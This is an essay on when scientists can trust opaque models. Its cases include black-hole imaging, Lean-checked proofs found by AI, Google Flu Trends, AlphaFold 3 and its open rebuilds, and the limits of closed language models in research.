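The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to get roughly the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. Each pair of telescopes supplies only a small sample of what that single telescope would record, and many different images fit the samples. Imaging programs choose among these images by adding assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth. To make sure that the assumptions aren't creating the picture, the astronomers use several imaging methods and trust only the features on which the methods agree. The methods agree on the bright ring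 but not on the positions of the bright spots on it.

Analysis is so slow that the 2019 image of M87\*, the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87, used data from 2017, and an image published in 2024 used data from 2018. A planned expansion would increase observing from about a week a year to about three months, so a fast neural network would be very useful.

Doboszewski and Elder are encouraged by a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in its images, and researchers trained a network on these trails. The network found 2,487 more candidates, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Almost a third were unconfirmed, so the network's detection alone was not enough reason to accept any one candidate. But experts can judge by eye whether an image shows a trail, so the search as a whole was reliable without anyone needing to know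 how the network worked.

They propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Scientists study the biases it may introduce and keep track of them.
3. Scientists first test it in conditions that they have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three conditions are enough for repeat observations of familiar black holes at a familiar resolution. For anything beyond that, such as sharper images, the method must also meet the fourth. If it does, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to require that it be interpretable.

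A model trained on too narrow a range of data can fail outside that range. In 2022, cosmologists trained networks on about a million simulated galaxies. A network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from data on a single galaxy in it. But networks trained on galaxies from the IllustrisTNG family of simulations failed on galaxies from the SIMBA family, and vice versa. Testing on a million more galaxies from the same family would not have revealed the failure.

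Some impressive results also fail the conditions. A program called PRIMO produced an image of M87\* about twice as sharp as the original by learning from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes how fine details correlate with coarse ones. PRIMO doesn't use a neural network and is fairly easy to understand, but Doboszewski and Elder still advise against relying on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no independent method can check them. PRIMO's simulations also assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same data, so its agreement with that analysis is weaker evidence than it looks.

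They are more worried about the simulations. To infer physical properties from an image, astronomers compare it with simulations of hot plasma circling a black hole. For Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy, the collaboration tested its simulations against 11 observed facts, including the size of the source and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations matched all 11. When the astronomers set aside the two facts about variability, two simulations consistently matched the other nine. Six less conventional simulations passed at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran the simulation for longer.

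The astronomers can't tell whether the simulations leave out some physics, one of the 11 facts is mistaken or misapplied, or numerical errors spoiled a prediction. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because nobody can trace their successes and failures to particular features. By contrast, astronomers can compare a network's image with those that slower methods produce from the same data. Any network trained on the plasma simulations will also inherit their faults. M87\* is less troubling because a clear group of simulations reproduces its observed properties.

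Their comparison is persuasive, but it mixes the problem of deciding whether to trust simulations with the problem of repairing them. The 11 tests worked well as a check on trust, because they showed that no simulation of Sagittarius A\* is fully adequate. Opacity prevents the repair, which requires knowing why the simulations fail. Alvarado is right here that people who have to fix an unreliable program can't ignore how it works, even though users of a reliable one often can.

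### When a model only makes suggestions

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks a network's accuracy on test data usually falls short of what scientists require before they accept a claim. But he argues that opacity does no harm if the network only suggests ideas that scientists then establish in some other way. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which people assess the reasons for believing it. For example, a chemist can get an idea from a dream, because colleagues will judge the idea by the experiment that follows.

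In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between two ways of describing a knot, one geometric and one algebraic. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so some connection probably existed. They then measured which inputs affected its accuracy most and found that three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved it:

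|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a constant, and the volume and injectivity radius are other geometric properties of the knot. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so doubts about the network can't weaken it.

The other case concerns earthquakes. The best existing theory of where aftershocks occur scored 0.583 on the measure Wu and Zhang used, hardly better than guessing, while a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of them, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. The existing theory had included none of the three. Duede argues that the revised theory must be judged on its own predictions and its fit with physics, regardless of how the researchers came to think of it.

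Duede's argument holds as long as the later test is independent and demanding. The mathematicians had a proof, but geophysicists have to use data, and earthquakes that helped suggest a theory can't fairly test it. These conditions are harder to meet when a network suggests many hypotheses. If 100 of them are false and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about five will pass. The argument also doesn't support a projection for 2100, because nobody can then test the projection in another way.

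### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a neural network or a random process wrote the proof.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed almost two decades earlier. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run, and the proof passed a check in Lean.

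Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. He had reason to value the certificate, because Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had earlier announced a proof of the same conjecture and then retracted it. Aaronson reported in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they did so after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step.

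Certificates matter even more for proofs that are too long to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second. By Durán and Formanek's definition it is as opaque as a large simulation, but a computer can check every line.

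People still have to trust Lean, so a certificate doesn't remove the need for a reliable process. But Lean's proof checker is small and public, so experts can inspect it. The checker's transparency makes up for the opacity of the system that found the proof. Somebody also has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would pass too. Confirming this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

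A certificate gives grounds for trusting a theorem but does not explain why it is true. For an explanation, readers of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof can turn to an exposition by four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford. A certificate also does not stop people from drawing the wrong conclusions. The result rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. But Aaronson complained that one professor had told his 137,000 followers that it meant the end of "quantum supremacy", the goal of building quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones.

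A few other kinds of result are almost as easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers. An astronomer can look at a picture to see whether it shows an asteroid trail. Such checks work because they take far less work than finding the answer and require nothing from the system that found it.

Claims about a target system can seldom be proved. A proof works from axioms and definitions that people have written down in full, and nobody has such a list for the atmosphere. Mathematicians might one day prove that a climate program solves its equations to within a stated error, which would verify the program. Scientists would still have to observe real clouds to learn whether they behave as the equations assume, and those observations would cover only the conditions that have occurred so far.

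## Models whose code, data or weights are withheld

Most results about the world are harder to check than a proof, so outsiders often want to examine the model that produced them. Sometimes the model's owner chooses to withhold it. Such secrecy is the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms, but its figures come out one to two weeks late. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day.

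Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain the method. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and counted how often people made each one every week. A program tested each search separately to see how closely its popularity followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. The top 45 searches together gave the best fit, and a simple model turned them into an estimate:

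logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

P is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The team fitted β₀ and β₁ to past data. On 42 weeks of data held back from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The Google Flu Trends model was simple enough that anyone with its 45 searches and their weekly counts could have rebuilt it quickly, but Google never published the searches. The paper gives only their topics, such as 11 searches about flu complications and eight about cold and flu remedies.

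The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern, and Google revised the model that year. The new version overestimated flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. In February 2013, Nature reported that the model's estimate was more than double the CDC's. From August 2011 to September 2013, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Simply projecting the CDC's figures forward worked better, even when those figures were three weeks old.

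In 2014, "The Parable of Google Flu", published in Science, blamed the failure of Google Flu Trends partly on how Google had chosen the searches. Google compared 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in each of nine regions. If each unrelated search had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting that well by luck, about 50 of them would. The paper called the original version "part flu detector, part winter detector" because other searches fitted only by also peaking in winter, including some in the top 100 about high school basketball.

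The critics also blamed changes to Google's search engine. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In 2011, it had begun suggesting further searches to its users, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could have prompted people without flu to search for it. The critics found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with Flu Trends' errors.

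That is good evidence, but the critics couldn't confirm the explanation because they didn't know whether those searches were among the 45. They also couldn't repeat the original analysis, and they said that even someone with all of Google's data couldn't have done so from the published description. They therefore made transparency and replicability part of their diagnosis. Scientists have to be able to reassess work they build on, and other researchers were ready to improve the estimates. The critics showed that improvement was possible by combining Flu Trends with the CDC's older figures, which gave an average error less than half that of Flu Trends alone.

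The CDC's reports showed that Flu Trends was wrong, but secrecy kept outsiders from finding out exactly why and from repairing it. Secrecy also made the early record hard to use. The correlation of 0.97 came from a search engine that Google then changed, and users could not tell which changes mattered. Google later closed public access to the service, according to *Bring back Google Flu Trends*.

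### AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds

In May 2024, Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a neural network from Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs. The network predicts the shapes that proteins take when they join with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. DeepMind had released the code and weights of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, and other scientists had adapted them for tasks such as designing new proteins. It released neither for AlphaFold 3, and outsiders could use the model only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day.

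In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to Nature's editors, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested the publication of the AlphaFold3 paper without its code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning it into a working program would take months.

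The website was also a poor way to test the model. At ten predictions a day, one user would need at least 30 days to run the 300 tests, all successful, needed to show a failure rate below about 1%, and 300 days to show one below 0.1%. Scientists could have divided the tests among themselves, but the site did not accept new drug-like molecules, which prevented outsiders from testing one of the paper's central claims.

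More than 500 scientists had signed the letter when DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Undark counted more than 1,000 signatures by May 28. DeepMind later let anyone download the code for non-commercial use. According to a Nature report that Human Progress quotes, only academic scientists could get the weights, and they had to request them.

By then, other groups were rebuilding the model in what MIT News describes as a worldwide race to produce a version that companies could use. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues at MIT released Boltz-1 with its training code, weights and data, and report that it is as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In October 2025, a group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University released OpenFold3. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes it as a reconstruction of AlphaFold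 3. According to Drug Discovery Online (2025), its developers want it to become a "bitwise reproduction", which is about the strictest standard of replication possible. In 2026 they added the training data and training code, and reported through Business Wire that the model was competitive with AlphaFold 3.

Hugging Face's *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* now lists models from several other groups, including the Chinese company ByteDance. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that three newer open models beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. It also reports that many earlier models did worse than their makers had claimed when others tested them, which is a good reason to want models that outsiders can test.

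The rebuilds count against premise 4, that an opaque pipeline keeps other people from rebuilding a model. They are also good evidence that AlphaFold 3's general method works, though not that each of its published results is correct, because Boltz-1's makers changed parts of the method. But the rebuilding required skilled teams, a lot of computing and a detailed published description.

A company may also withhold the description of its method. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it reports is more accurate than AlphaFold 3. The company published a 27-page technical report but has no plans to reveal how the system works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. AlQuraishi called it a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details". A scientist at the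 drug company Takeda pointed out that outsiders can't tell how much of IsoDDE's performance comes from private data. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz's developers, doubts that such data were essential. Anyone who wants to match IsoDDE therefore has to guess whether to look for better data or a better method. Isomorphic has also developed other versions, including some for its partners, so the published results may not hold for the versions in use.

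### Three problems with closed language models

Many researchers now use commercial language models, which raise the same difficulties. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, compare closed models with open-weight models. A closed model, such as ChatGPT used in a browser, takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure. Anyone with a suitable computer can download and run an open-weight model. The paper identifies three problems with closed models.

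A provider can change a model without changing its name, so a result from one month may not hold a few months later. When researchers tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on judging whether numbers were prime, performance differed by as much as 60% from March to June. Nobody can repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn them. Such changes are a serious problem for computational reliabilists in particular, because a good record supports trust in a model only as long as the model stays the same.

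A closed model usually contains more than a language model, which makes it hard to tell which part produced a result. This is the credit assignment problem. The provider may add web search, filters that block some answers, or a system prompt (instructions that the program places before the user's text). A language model with a calculator, for example, does better at arithmetic than the same model alone. A psychologist testing whether reading text is enough to learn multiplication could mistake the calculator's answers for the language model's.

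The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns only text, and many experiments need the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of Marissa, who forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. To find out whether a model's text is physically plausible, researchers can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Suppose one model gives "leaves" 2% and "water" 0.01%, while another gives each 1%. If "clothes" is the most probable word in both models, both may print it, and the difference will not show in the text.

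A researcher could run the first model 30,000 times and expect to see "water" about three times. But many systems discard improbable words before choosing one, in which case "water" would never appear. Asking the model for its probabilities doesn't help either, because it has no direct access to them.

### Which questions a closed model can answer

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that how much these problems matter depends on what researchers want to learn. The table gives their verdict and an example question for each goal.

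| Goal | Example question | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Can any system do this task? | Yes | Yes |
| Finding solutions that people can check | Is there a proof of this theorem? | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | How often does this model answer correctly? | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Comparison | Does this model do better than that one? | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
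| Interpretation from behavior | Do larger models of this type reason better? | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Interpretation from internal workings | Which part of the network produces this behavior? | No | Sometimes |

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, and that result stands even if the provider changes the model the next day. Solutions that people can check also remain valid when the model is withheld. Lean's certificate for the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is just as good even though the model that found the proof isn't public. Closed models can also be the right thing to study when the question is about the products themselves, such as how a popular chatbot affects its users.

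The verdicts on evaluation and comparison are rather strict. If a result holds in every version researchers try over a year, and in models from several companies, it probably doesn't depend on one company's hidden prompt. This is robustness analysis, and its usual weakness is that all the models might share the same fault. But researchers learn more from it than Michaelov and colleagues allow.

On the other hand, the table overstates what open weights make possible. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and nobody can discover this from the weights alone. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend choosing models that come with their training data where possible. Answering questions about how a model learned may also require its training code, checkpoints (copies saved during training), or several training runs from different random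 starting weights.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language models in place of human subjects because a model can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply. They need a key that translates the model's answers into claims about people. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, finds two attitudes to replacing human subjects in this way.

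Trustful researchers accept a model if its answers match those of real people and stay consistent with the person it is simulating. They are close to computational reliabilists because they judge the model by its results. Distrustful researchers object that a model can reach the right answers in the wrong way. They want evidence that its internal processes correspond to those of a human mind. Flórez Sánchez thinks language models are useful for exploration but that other methods must supplement them. Trustful researchers should test more complex patterns of behavior, and distrustful ones should look for closer parallels between how models and minds process information.

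Secrecy is worse for the distrustful, who can't examine a closed model's internal processing. The trustful can still compare the model's answers with people's, but their findings apply only to the version they tested, along with any hidden prompt.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) agree with skeptics on one point, that matching human behavior isn't enough to explain it. They want researchers to state the rule that connects a model's output to a measurement of people, which they call a linking hypothesis. The choice of rule determines how much access to the model researchers need.

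| What researchers take from the model | What they compare it with | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers to the instructions people received | People's answers | Text output |
| The surprisal of a word | How long people take to read or respond | Word probabilities |
| Distances between its internal representations | Judgments of how typical things are, or response times | Internal states |
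| The length of its intermediate reasoning | Response times or mental effort | The reasoning text |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. The hypothesis is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. Surprisal often does predict reading times, although larger models don't always predict them better than smaller ones.

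Even a good match shows only that a model could work like a mind. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in design or training, or removing parts of a model, to find out which features the match depends on. These tests can identify what matters in the model, but not yet what matters in people. Some of the comparisons require more than the final weights. For example, researchers need checkpoints from a model's training to study whether its progress resembles a child's.

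Other researchers put many simulated people together. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, propose a scale for judging what such simulations can explain, and illustrate it with language-model agents on an imaginary social network:

- Level 0: The agents post and reply, but the researchers haven't said what they are trying to reproduce.
- Level 1: The researchers define polarization as a measurable pattern, and the simulation produces it.
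- Level 2: They propose a cause, such as a feed that promotes popular posts to users who already agree with them, and state which parts of the simulation stand for which parts of the real network.
- Level 3: They add evidence, for example by taking the agents' opinions from surveys and showing that polarization falls when they weaken the feed's effect.

Level 2 is a how-possibly explanation, and more evidence at level 3 brings it closer to a how-actually one. Much of the field has not reached that point. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on believability, meaning that people or language models judged whether the simulation seemed realistic. They also criticize researchers who treat evidence that each agent works well as evidence about the whole society. For example, showing that an agent remembers what it read yesterday does not explain why a network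 becomes polarized.

Researchers can still run the experiment at level 3 with a closed model, since they wrote the feed and can change it. But they can't change the provider's filters. A filter that blocks the angriest replies may make the simulated network calmer, and an update to the filter could change the result even if the researchers' own code stays the same. Zhao and colleagues sensibly include model versions and hidden prompts in their checklist.

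Researchers might accept these drawbacks if closed models imitated people much better. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) compared one closed model with three small open-weight ones on 14 psychology studies. Many Labs 2, a large project, had repeated these studies with new participants, and nine replicated while five did not. In one study, people were more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. The team generated 1,000 sets of answers from each model in each setup. If the original effect appeared, they counted this as a prediction that the study would replicate.

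The predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. The best highlighted scores were 77% for Mistral 7B, 67% for Llama 3 8B and 55% for Qwen 2 7B, compared with 67% for the closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because predicting that all 14 studies would replicate would score 78%. The models also gave unusable answers for some studies. Of the studies that remained, the reported figures imply that Mistral was right about eight of 11 and GPT-4o about six of ten. Mistral flagged three of the four failures in its set as doubtful, but also two of the seven successes. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that they need a larger sample. Their results give no reason to prefer the closed model, but they are too few to show that the open ones are as good.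 All four models are also now old.

The answers also varied much less than people's do. An effect size is often the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, so it becomes very large when nearly every answer is the same. At low temperature settings, which make a model's output less random, some effect sizes exceeded 4 and one reached 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2.

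The results of Many Labs 2 were public years before anyone trained these models, so the models may have picked up the findings from text about them. Open weights can't rule this out, and none of the four models comes with its full training data, so outsiders can't check.

### Reasons for withholding

Google had a good reason to withhold the search logs behind Flu Trends, because publishing them would have exposed what people had searched for, including their illnesses. But as critics pointed out, privacy is not a reason to withhold totals that identify nobody. Google could have published the 45 searches that Flu Trends used and their weekly counts.

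Security is sometimes a stronger reason, because nobody can take back a dangerous program once others have copied it. Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, mentioned biosecurity when Retraction Watch asked her about AlphaFold 3 for *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). But she was describing what the journal considers in general, and DeepMind never explicitly gave this as its reason, according to an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of biochemists. Even a real danger would not explain why a reviewer couldn't see the code in confidence.

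DeepMind said it wanted to protect commercial interests. Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies may profit from their inventions, but object to a journal lending its authority to results that nobody can reproduce. One reader of Retraction Watch replied that a partial publication is better than none. IsoDDE makes this a reasonable point, since AlphaFold 3's incomplete description was enough to start several rebuilds. But the point only supports letting companies publish announcements, not treating them as results that others have been able to check.

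### Partial remedies

Owners can solve some of these problems without publishing everything. Providers of closed models could let researchers choose an exact version and credibly promise to keep it available for several years. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this. Researchers can still report which version they used and when, and those who use open weights can keep a copy. Even a fixed version won't always give the same text for the same prompt. Giabbanelli (2026), in *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation*, warns that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make a language model's output repeatable. Researchers should therefore compare many runs, as they do with other models that have random elements.

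Controlled access gives selected people more than the public gets. A journal could require that reviewers see the code, and a company could give weights to academics, as DeepMind eventually did. A provider could also offer its language model without the added prompts and filters, and report the probability of any word a researcher chooses, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. Companies can sometimes even use private data to train a shared model. Science News reports that five drug companies are training OpenFold3 together while keeping their data secret from one another. Controlled access may be enough for trust if the people who get it are independent and competent, though everyone else has to rely on their word.

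Two public projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, let researchers examine the internal states of large open-weight models on shared computers. This helps researchers who can't afford the hardware, but it doesn't give them access to models whose owners withhold the weights.

The most complete remedy is to use models whose makers publish the weights, training data, training code and checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as three such families of language models. With one of these, a psychologist could search the training data for the studies she wants to simulate, remove them and retrain the model, if she could afford the computing. She would learn nothing certain about ChatGPT, so anyone who wants to know how ChatGPT affects its users still has to study ChatGPT.
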